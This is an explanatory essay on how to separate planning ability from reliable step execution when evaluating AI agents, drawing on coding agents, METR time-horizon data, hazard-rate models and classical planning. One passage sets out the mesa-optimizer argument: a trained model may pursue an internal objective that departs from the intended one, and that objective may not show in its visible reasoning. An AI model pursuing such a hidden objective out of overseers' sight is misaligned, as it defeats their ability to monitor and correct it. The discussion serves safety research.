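# Telling planning from reliable execution in evaluations of AI agents

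## What planning is, and where an agent's plan can come from

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. Developers and researchers mostly rate agents by whether they finish. An agent that finishes a long task may have planned, but it may also have followed a plan that somebody else wrote, or taken a long series of obvious steps without making a mistake. The difference matters for predicting how the agent will do on an unfamiliar task, where nobody has written the plan and the obvious step may be wrong.

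### One agent and one bug

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early coding agent that is a convenient example. The agent receives the code of a real software project and a written report of a fault (an "issue"), and it must edit the code so that the project's tests pass. In one of the paper's illustrations, the fault is in a 3,093-line file that solves Diophantine equations, which need whole-number solutions. The code sorts equations into types before solving them, but it was assigning some equations to a type without checking that all their powers matched. The agent opened the file at the right place, wrote that it needed to add this check, and replaced four lines.

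Each step of SWE-agent consists of a thought and a command, a pattern that comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model picks each action based on its context, which is the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far. A command to edit a file changes the file, and the environment sends back an observation, whereas a thought only changes the context that the model reads at the next step. The text that a model writes before acting or answering is its visible reasoning, or chain of thought.

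The scaffold, which some papers call the "harness", is the software around the model: the prompts, tools, memory and the loop itself. SWE-agent's scaffold, for example, shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, rejects edits that contain certain errors, and shortens all but the last five observations to one line each. The model only takes in text and produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run of computation through the network, so a forty-token thought takes forty passes.

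So a model could look ahead in writing, over many forward passes, or in its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each token. Lookahead in the activations is internal planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls it "latent planning" and contrasts it with chain of thought, whose intermediate steps can be read.

### A weak definition and a stronger one

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as "Deciding what steps to take, and in what sequence", and execution as carrying out those steps. The distinction is useful because execution can fail on its own. Models that were given the plan and every fact they needed still made mistakes as the number of steps grew. This definition of planning works well for isolating execution, but it is too broad for a test of planning because a fixed recipe meets it. For example, an agent that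 always searches, reproduces the bug, edits and tests has decided its steps and their order before reading any of the code.

Under the stronger definition, planning means choosing present actions by working out what alternative courses of action would lead to. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can never pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, also emphasize that later outcomes must be able to change early decisions.

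This gives an evaluator something to vary. Suppose the missing check in the Diophantine code could go either in the function that sorts equations, which is the shorter fix, or in the solver that runs afterwards, and that another module relies on the sorting function's old behaviour. An agent that plans, and that can find out about the other module, puts the check in the solver. If the evaluator then deletes the other module and leaves the issue and the faulty lines unchanged, there is no longer a reason for the longer fix. The planning agent should switch to the shorter one, while an agent working from habit makes the same edit both times.

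This definition does not require the agent to contain an explicit simulator of its environment, though many older definitions did. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) challenged those definitions with a network that had no such simulator but did very well at Sokoban, and solved considerably more puzzles when given extra time before its first move. Bush and colleagues therefore require only that the agent predict consequences in some way. That is the right choice for language models, which also have no separate simulator. However, it is hard to tell from the outside whether an agent is making such predictions, and Bush and colleagues had to look inside the network to find out.

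Whether a plan is correct is a separate question from whether the agent worked it out itself. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the definition used in classical planning, where a plan is valid if every action is possible in the state where the agent takes it and the final state satisfies the goal. A program can check this, and the check is much stricter than a success rate, because a run can reach its goal after an illegal step. The paper concludes that claims about planning need evidence from validated actions. That evidence is necessary but not sufficient, because a plan copied from a manual is as valid as one worked out on the spot. An agent that does plan can also mispredict and produce an invalid plan.

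The same researchers separate planning before acting, where the system must submit a complete plan at the start, from planning while acting, where it can look, act and look again. Bug fixing is mostly planning while acting. The agent cannot see what a file contains until it opens it, so any initial plan will be partly a plan for finding things out.

### Five routes to the same repair

The test suite records that the Diophantine bug is gone. At least five different processes could have got rid of it.

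The task may leave the agent nothing to decide. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) manually checked the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a popular bug-fixing benchmark, and found that 4.3% of the issues contained the exact patch. Other issues may quote an error message with a file name and line number, and each step then follows naturally from the latest output. If tests show that an edit failed, the agent can undo it and try another, and with enough attempts, trial and error replaces foresight.

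The scaffold can also supply the plan. Xia and colleagues built a system, Agentless, in which it supplies the whole plan. The software shows the model the project's file tree and prompts it to pick out the files that look suspicious, then the classes and functions within them, then the lines. It then prompts the model for several candidate patches and for tests that reproduce the bug, runs the tests and submits the highest-ranked patch. The model never chooses what to do next. The engineers made one plan, in the weak sense, and the system follows it for every bug. In 2024 it fixed 96 of the 300 bugs, more than any open-source agent had managed at the time.

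Agents with more freedom often get a similar plan in words. SWE-agent and OpenHands, another coding scaffold, tell the model in the system prompt to navigate to the bug, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch, as Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Plan to Action*. Some frameworks also put workflow-like guidance into the tool descriptions, as Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lita*. Worked examples in a prompt can also supply a plan. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces ReAct's success in a text-based game mainly to how closely the examples resembled the task, rather than to alternating thoughts and actions.

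A third possibility is that the model wrote the plan itself. It might write that the check could go in either of two functions, trace what each edit would break, and choose. If that comparison settles the choice, the agent has planned in the strong sense, and the planning is visible in the text. But the model might have made the same edit without writing the text. Liu and colleagues note that even the plan in the system prompt is only advisory, since nothing in the software enforces it. A plan the model writes for itself is also only advisory.

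An agent's plan can also come from memory. A cached policy is a learned response to a familiar kind of situation, produced without fresh lookahead, and bug reports are very familiar. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from SWE-agent's prompt, the agents fell back on workflows of their own that overlapped with the deleted one to varying degrees. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training, which is probably right. But an agent reasoning from scratch might also conclude that it should reproduce a bug before fixing it, so the order of the phases alone doesn't show whether the agent recalled its workflow or reasoned its way to it. In the extreme case, the model has seen the project's actual fix in training and recalls the patch.

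The last route is internal lookahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a demanding standard for it. The model must internally represent a future word or concept, and that representation must both cause the word to appear and shape the text leading up to it. For instance, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In the Qwen-3 models they studied, which have up to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead when completing rhymes. Choosing between "a" and "an" also takes much less foresight than predicting what an edit will break three files away. However, these models are small by current standards, and the models in today's leading agents may not share their limits.

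Two models can also write rhyming couplets by different processes, and a reader could not tell from the couplets which model had planned. Earlier researchers found that Claude, Anthropic's model, picks a rhyme word in advance and builds the line towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, succeeds at the same task by improvising.

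Real runs combine these routes. The order of the phases may come from the prompt, the choice of file from the issue, and the form of the test from habit, while one decision in the middle may need foresight. Asking which decisions in a run depended on looking ahead is therefore better than asking whether the whole run was planned.

### Confounds and ablations

A confound is something other than the thing under study that could produce the same result. In a test of internal lookahead, the other four routes are all confounds, and so is the amount of computation. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the heavier prompting strategies, which were meant to improve planning, used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as simply asking for the answer, with no clear gain. If there had been a gain, the extra text could have caused it without any planning.

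An ablation removes or replaces one component and holds the rest fixed to measure what that component contributes. Yao and colleagues ablated their method by deleting the thoughts from the worked examples in the prompt and keeping the actions. On a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 27.4% to 25.7%. This small drop can't be attributed to planning in particular, because the ablation also removed thoughts used to extract facts from passages and do arithmetic.

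### Three questions that need different controls

"Does the agent plan?" can mean three things, depending on how much of the system counts as the agent.

| Question | What the agent may use | What the test has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the whole system plan? | The model, its written reasoning, the tools and everything in the scaffold | Tasks that yield to obvious steps, trial and error, or memory |
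| Does the model plan when it may write? | The model and its own text, in a scaffold with no workflow or search built in | The same, plus plans that come from prompts, examples or tool descriptions, and written plans that do not affect the actions |
| Do the weights carry out lookahead unaided? | The forward passes that produce the action, with no reasoning text first | All of the above, plus search that the model does in writing |

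An agent system can plan even if the model inside it would not plan on its own. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold, FLARE, that simulates what would follow from each candidate action, uses the outcomes to choose one, takes it, and then repeats the process. With FLARE, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model frequently beat GPT-4o using step-by-step reasoning. The whole system clearly plans, but the search algorithm is part of the scaffold, so the system's success is not evidence that the Llama model would look ahead without it.

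Wang and colleagues go further and treat ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, a rule that takes whatever looks best now. This may be a fair description of how models often behave, but it is too strong as a general claim about written reasoning. A model that writes out two fixes, works through the consequences of each and picks the better one is looking ahead, whatever the method is called. Whether models do this is part of the second question, which has to be settled by experiment.

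The third question is the hardest to pose cleanly. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) say in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that it is unclear how far language models plan without external supports such as chain-of-thought prompting. Switching off an agent's visible reasoning does not remove every support, because the agent still reads its own past commands and their results, which can serve as notes. A single decision made before any such record exists is a cleaner test.

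That question matters beyond benchmarking because training might produce a network that runs a search of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself such a search, over the network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues called a trained network that is also an optimizer a "mesa-optimizer", and asked when training would produce one.

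Their argument comes with a small model. Let *P* be the total optimization that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. The environment has *N* different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend part of its effort, *f(x)*, on giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of search whenever it runs, and the rest goes on tuning responses in advance. The tuning has to cover all *N* situations. The search can go entirely into whichever one comes up. Each situation therefore gets

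(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

bits in total, and more search pays as long as the next bit of it costs fewer than *N* bits of training. If that bit costs 50, search wins once there are more than 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that rests on questionable simplifications, but the direction is plausible: the more varied the environment, the worse the bargain in memorizing responses.

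The argument extends naturally to long-horizon training, though it depends on the variety of situations, not the length of the task. Long tasks branch, so two runs of the same task soon reach different situations, which raises *N*. A thousand-step task that keeps returning to the same few situations would not raise it. However, a model that is allowed to write can search in text. Training might then improve the written search and leave little lookahead in the activations, in which case the hypothesis would hold for the model together with its text but not for the weights alone.

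A network with its own search has its own objective, which may match the intended one only on the training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Later, in mazes with blue doors, it heads efficiently for other red things. An overseer might be able to read the wrong objective in the text if the search runs in writing, but the visible reasoning may contain no trace of that objective if the search runs in the activations.

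## Why completing longer tasks does not by itself show better planning

AI agents now finish much longer tasks than they did in 2024, but this does not by itself show that they plan better. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so an agent that makes fewer mistakes will finish longer tasks even if its planning has not improved. The effect is larger than most people would guess.

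### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose an agent follows a fixed recipe of *n* steps. It gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened earlier, and it cannot repair a mistake. Its chance of finishing is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. To find the length it completes with probability *s*, set *p*^*n* = *s* and take logarithms:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. An agent that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693. The second agent can complete tasks ten times as long because it makes a tenth as many errors, even though both agents follow the same procedure.

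When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is close to −(1 − *p*), so the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues, who derive the formula, point out that this improvement would hardly show on a benchmark of single steps. On such a benchmark, going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one point. The length also depends heavily on the success rate required. The 99% agent completes 69-step tasks 50% of the time, but reaches 80% only on tasks of 22 steps or fewer.

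Real agents can often repair their mistakes, which violates one of the assumptions, but this too can let them complete longer tasks without planning better. If the 99% agent notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% and it again reaches about 693 steps. Trial and error guided by failing tests can be enough for a coding agent to make such repairs.

### Long tasks with nothing to plan

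Sinha and colleagues built a task in which only execution can go wrong, because the model is given both the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan is a sequence of words, which the experimenters supply one per turn. On each turn, the model must look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

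The models received two scores. Step accuracy is the share of updates that are correct given the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. A model that makes a mistake on the third turn and then adds correctly will have high step accuracy, but its run counts as a failure from the third turn on.

The main experiment used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters and no visible reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% step accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. A model with a constant error rate would have to get about 4.5% of steps wrong to lose half its runs by turn 15, so Qwen3-32B's step accuracy evidently dropped after the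 first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no planning. Looking up numbers and adding them caused almost no errors when the researchers tested each operation alone. The errors came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

Accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the runs went on, which could have been because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfectly correct history, the models were less accurate than on the first turn, which is the effect of length. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but errors in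 the history still made them less accurate. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own past mistakes. They think this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is likely.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early, because task accuracy depends only on the first mistake, and no mistakes come before it. Self-conditioning matters more in ordinary agent tasks, where an agent can still succeed after an early mistake, but that mistake may lead to others. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This estimate is rough because the annotations are subjective. But the failures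 they counted included overlong or illogical plans that resulted from earlier errors, so apparent bad planning late in a run may have started as an execution error.

Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before each answer. At turn 100, they were as accurate with a history of only wrong answers as with a correct history. Their training may have taught them to aim for success rather than a likely continuation of the text. The software also deletes their earlier reasoning, which may help by letting them approach each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or recheck their totals did not eliminate self-conditioning, but hiding older turns from them reduced it.

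Thinking before answering also let models do far more in one go. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once, models that had to answer directly could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With reasoning, and a required accuracy of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These scores are from 2025 models and are out of date, but they show an 18-fold difference in the length of task the models could complete, on a task that required almost no planning. So when visible reasoning helps an agent finish longer tasks, it may be improving the agent's bookkeeping rather than its planning.

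Failing at a longer task does not by itself show poor planning, either. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, took the failure of reasoning models on longer versions of puzzles as a sign that they could not really reason. Sinha and colleagues reasonably object that the models followed the correct procedure for many steps before going wrong, so they had the right plan but failed to carry it out.

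The dictionary task is artificial, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. It offers no choice of actions and has only one correct plan, and the scoring gives no credit for self-correction. It shows that execution can limit the length of tasks a model completes, but not whether execution is the limit in real software work. The best-known data on that question come from METR.

### METR's time horizon

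METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then make several attempts at the same tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model METR fits a logistic curve:

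log-odds of success = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time in minutes, *α* reflects the model's overall ability, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero, which is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, the fit gave *α* = 4.13 and *β* = 0.70, so its 50% horizon was about an hour. The 80% horizon on the same curve was about 15 minutes.

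METR describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long an agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR also requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split up, so it doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. Its example of a coherent task is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems. This rule excludes mere repetition, but it still allows a long chain of obvious steps in which each needs the result of the one before.

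Horizons have grown very quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the best models could already complete nearly all the hard tasks, and METR came to regard measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

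The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks directly from the pattern of AI successes and failures. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

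Other abilities can also limit the horizon. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, due to weaknesses such as poor perception. The same model can therefore have very different horizons in two domains even if it plans equally far ahead in both.

The models did worse on the tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of the designs useful. So long time horizons on checkable tasks don't guarantee good work on open-ended ones. It is unclear whether the models lacked planning ability, since a useless evaluation can also come from poor taste or from not knowing what METR needs.

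### Half-lives, declining hazards and hard subtasks

If success rates fall with task length in a regular way, the shape of the decline might show why agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed as the simplest possibility that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success would then decay exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. This is the *p*^*n* formula with human minutes in place of steps.

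Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days'. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was about 0.25, close enough that noise could explain the difference. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

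On this reading, better reliability could explain all the growth in horizons. An agent with a one-hour half-life fails on average about once every hour and a half of human-equivalent work, and an agent with a 40-hour half-life fails about once every 58 hours. The model does not require the second agent to look further ahead than the first.

Humans did not fit so well. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. A constant hazard would predict less than 1%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that comes from halving the success rate at each doubling of length, where his own model squares it.)

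Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool in survival analysis that allows the hazard to change. If *T* is the 50% horizon, it can be written as

probability of success = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant when *k* is 1 and declines over time when *k* is below 1, so with a lower *k* than 1, an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. The human value predicts a 22% success rate at twelve hours, close to what METR observed. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but *k* showed no clear trend with size or capability.

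This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), because the estimate of *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. However, Hamilton had also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve, and neither was clearly better. Each was the better fit for seven of the language models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic.

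Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, had already offered a different explanation for the logistic curve. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include a very hard one, and the hardest one may decide the outcome. In Hilton's toy model, the task draws one random number for each subtask and the model draws a quantity of random numbers that represents its ability. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. If the model has *a* draws and the task has *b*, the highest number overall is equally likely to be any of the *a* + *b*, so the model wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *b* grows in proportion to human time, this becomes

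probability of success = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

which is METR's logistic curve with its slope fixed in advance. On a scale where the prediction is 1, METR's fitted slopes for AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Hilton suggests that they tend to be a little low because the human times are noisy, which flattens the curve.

The three curves give similar success rates near the horizon and very different ones far from it:

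| Model of failure | Task a tenth as long as the 50% horizon | Half as long | Twice as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (Ord, 2025) | 93% | 71% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Declining hazard, *k* = 0.6 (Hamilton) | 84% | 63% | 35% | 6% |
| Hardest subtask decides (Hilton) | 91% | 67% | 33% | 9% |

The curves would separate in the outer columns, but those are the hardest to measure. Hamilton calculates that telling the Weibull curve from the logistic at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of how long a task models can complete with 99% reliability already differ by a factor of 20.

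### Why the curve cannot identify planning

More data would show which curve is right but not why agents fail, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve.

Ord's 2025 paper mentions that an agent's hazard, its rate of failure per unit of time, can appear to decline when results are averaged over tasks with different hazards. Suppose an agent has a half-life (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the rest, and its hazard is constant within each task. Its average success rate falls by 42% as task length rises from zero to one hour, but by only 23% from one hour to two, because most of the remaining successes are on tasks with the longer half-life. An analyst who saw only the average would find a declining hazard and might credit the agent with correcting its errors.

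The overlap can even be exact. Let every task have its own constant hazard *h*, and let these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/*T*. Average success at length *t* is then

∫ e^(−*ht*) · *T*e^(−*hT*) d*h* = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

Hilton's formula is consistent with two accounts of why an agent fails. The agent may make random errors, at a higher rate on some tasks than others, or it may fail when it meets a subtask beyond its ability. Success rates by task length cannot distinguish these accounts, however much data is collected.

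METR's data also can't directly show whether hazards decline "as a task goes on", because they give the length of each task and whether each run succeeded, but not when a run went wrong. The declining hazard comes from comparing success on ten-minute tasks with success on different tasks that take ten hours, and long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. Hamilton accepts that the time a task takes humans and its difficulty are almost inseparable in these data.

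Any of these curves could reflect planning ability. Suppose an agent must make a decision requiring foresight once every ten steps, and it gets 91% of those decisions and 99.9% of the ordinary steps right. Its 50% horizon is about 67 steps, almost the same as that of an agent that gets every kind of step right 99% of the time. If training improves only the first agent's foresight, from 91% to 99%, its horizon grows about fivefold, to 364 steps, and its success rate still decays exponentially with task length. In Hilton's model, planning would be the ability that matters if a long task is hard because it contains one decision that needs deep lookahead.

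Better planning has probably contributed something to the growth in time horizons. Week-long software projects involve design choices that are hard to reverse, and trial and error becomes slow when each trial takes hours. But we can't tell from the horizon alone how much planning contributed.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Running the same task repeatedly gives some evidence about why agents fail. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over 2 hours, and that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were an independent coin flip, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result in all six of METR's usual attempts, so the outcome must depend heavily on the task. This counts against random slips that are equally likely on every task as the main cause of failure.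 It doesn't identify the actual cause, because the tasks that GPT-5 always failed may have required foresight, obscure knowledge or a tool it used badly.

A record of where each run first went wrong would be more informative than the length of the tasks completed. Evaluators could also start the agent from correct intermediate states. Its success rate should rise steadily as less of the task remains if slips are the problem, but jump once the starting point is past a particular decision if that decision is the problem. Giving the agent a clean history in some of these restarts and its own error-filled history in others would also measure self-conditioning, the effect of its earlier errors on its later steps. Evaluators can also give the agent a correct plan, called an oracle plan, and see how often it still fails.

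All of these comparisons need to use the same scaffold and the same limit on visible reasoning, because changing either can also change the score.

The most direct way to tell planning from reliable execution is to vary two properties of the task separately. Execution length is how many steps the agent must carry out correctly once the plan is known. Planning depth is how many steps ahead it must look to choose its present action correctly. In most existing tasks, the two rise together. An evaluator can lengthen a task by adding routine steps that leave the important decision unchanged, or deepen it by making the consequences of the first choice appear later while keeping the total number of steps fixed. A newer model that is only more reliable should gain most on long, shallow tasks. One that plans better should also gain on short, deep tasks, where reliability hardly matters because an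 agent that gets 99% of its steps right will get through five of them 95% of the time. However, short, deep tasks test planning only if the agent cannot find the right first action in some easier way than looking ahead.

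## Checking whether a task can be solved without looking ahead

Many tasks that seem to need planning can be solved without it. An evaluator can check this by giving the same task to policies that cannot plan. The simplest such policy does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returned immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work. In some of these tasks, the customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, and the grader mainly checks the database.

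### The audit

A fuller audit of an existing benchmark has six steps.

1. Write down a local score for actions. It may use the current state and the action's immediate result, but nothing that happens later. In a coding task, it could be the number of tests that pass after an edit.
2. Run a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest score.
3. Run a fixed workflow that somebody wrote before seeing the individual problems. Agentless is a ready-made one for bug fixing.
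4. Run a shallow-lookahead policy, which simulates two or three steps from each available action and compares the results.
5. Compute the optimum, meaning the best result that any policy could get. If the task is too large to search exhaustively, a known solution shows that the optimum is at least that good.
6. Report the gap between the optimum and the best policy that does not plan.

Suppose every problem has a solution, the greedy policy solves 70% of them, and the workflow solves 78%. An agent that solves 80% has given almost no evidence of planning. An agent that solves 95% has closed about three-quarters of the gap between the workflow and a perfect score. That is more interesting, but the agent may have done it with better knowledge or fewer slips. Success is weak evidence of planning when this gap is small, and even a large gap shows only that the baselines lacked something, which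 may not be the ability to plan.

The shallow-lookahead policy does plan, so it doesn't count as a baseline in step 6. It is included to measure how much foresight the task needs. If looking two steps ahead closes the gap, the benchmark isn't evidence of deep planning. Reporting results for each problem also helps, because an average gap of 20 points could come from a fifth of the problems, and the agent's score on those problems is more informative than its overall score.

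### Subgoals that interfere with each other

Greedy policies do well when a task splits into subgoals that can be achieved one after another. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if the agent can achieve them in some order without having to undo one to achieve the next. His counterexample is Rubik's Cube, where every published solution temporarily displaces pieces that were already in the right place.

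The Sussman anomaly is a much smaller example. It is named after Gerald Sussman, whose *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* describes HACKER, a program that worked on problems such as stacking blocks. At the start, block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The agent must build a tower with A on B and B on C. It can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

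If the agent starts with the subgoal "A on B", it moves C to the table and A onto B, but then it can't put B on C without taking A off again. If it starts with "B on C", it reaches that subgoal in one move, but C is still on top of A, so it has to remove B again to free A. The shortest solution switches between the subgoals by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

There are only three legal first moves, so the audit is easy to do by hand:

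| First move | Goals satisfied after this move | Most goals satisfied after one more move | Blocks in final position, counting up from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| B onto C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C to the table | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C onto B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A greedy policy that counts satisfied goals moves B onto C and gets stuck, since its only next move lowers the count. Looking two moves ahead is enough to avoid this mistake. But a greedy policy that uses the last column, counting correctly placed blocks from the table up, solves the puzzle in three moves without lookahead. Korf similarly argued that the subgoals interfere because of the particular pair chosen, and that adding "C on the table" as a third subgoal lets a program build the tower from the bottom without undoing anything.

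Even the original pair has a safe order, because the agent can achieve "B on C" first if it moves C to the table beforehand. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, a set of tutorial slides, gives a stricter condition, which the anomaly doesn't meet. Two subgoals are "trivially serializable" if every plan for one of them, within a given class of plans, can be extended to a plan for both. The one-move plan for "B on C" can't be extended this way without undoing "B on C".

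A simple fixed workflow also solves every blocks-world problem. It puts every block on the table, then builds each tower from the bottom up, and it moves no block more than twice. If a blocks-world test accepts any valid plan, an agent can therefore pass it without looking ahead, but a test that demands the shortest plan may require looking ahead.

A task with serializable subgoals can still be hard, because each subgoal may be hard to achieve. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) shows that a problem with *n* serializable subgoals can require an exponentially long solution.

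### Problem width

*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, by Lipovetzky and Geffner, offers a way to measure how hard the individual subgoals are. It uses breadth-first search, which tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on, modified to discard most of the states it reaches. At setting 1, the search keeps a state only if some fact is true there for the first time in the search. At setting 2, it also keeps a state if two facts are true together there for the first time. With *n* possible facts, the search keeps on the order of *n* states at setting 1 and *n*² at setting 2, instead of exponentially many.

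A problem's effective width is the lowest setting that solves it. Its formal width is the smallest *i* for which a chain of combinations of at most *i* facts leads from the start to the goal, where every shortest plan for one combination can be extended by one action into a shortest plan for the next. The formal width is never lower than the effective width.

Lipovetzky and Geffner split standard planning benchmarks into 37,921 problems with one goal each. Averaged across domains, 37% of the problems had effective width 1, 51% had width 2 and fewer than 12% had a greater width. So these benchmarks are difficult mostly because several goals must be satisfied together. Even on the full problems, a search that achieved one goal at a time while keeping those already achieved solved 819 of 1,150, compared with 789 for a standard search guided by an estimate of the remaining distance.

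One exception was Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, where the one-goal-at-a-time search solved only 3 of 30 problems and the guided search solved 23. Sokoban has dead ends, which are states from which the goal can't be reached, and a search that commits to each subgoal can end up in one.

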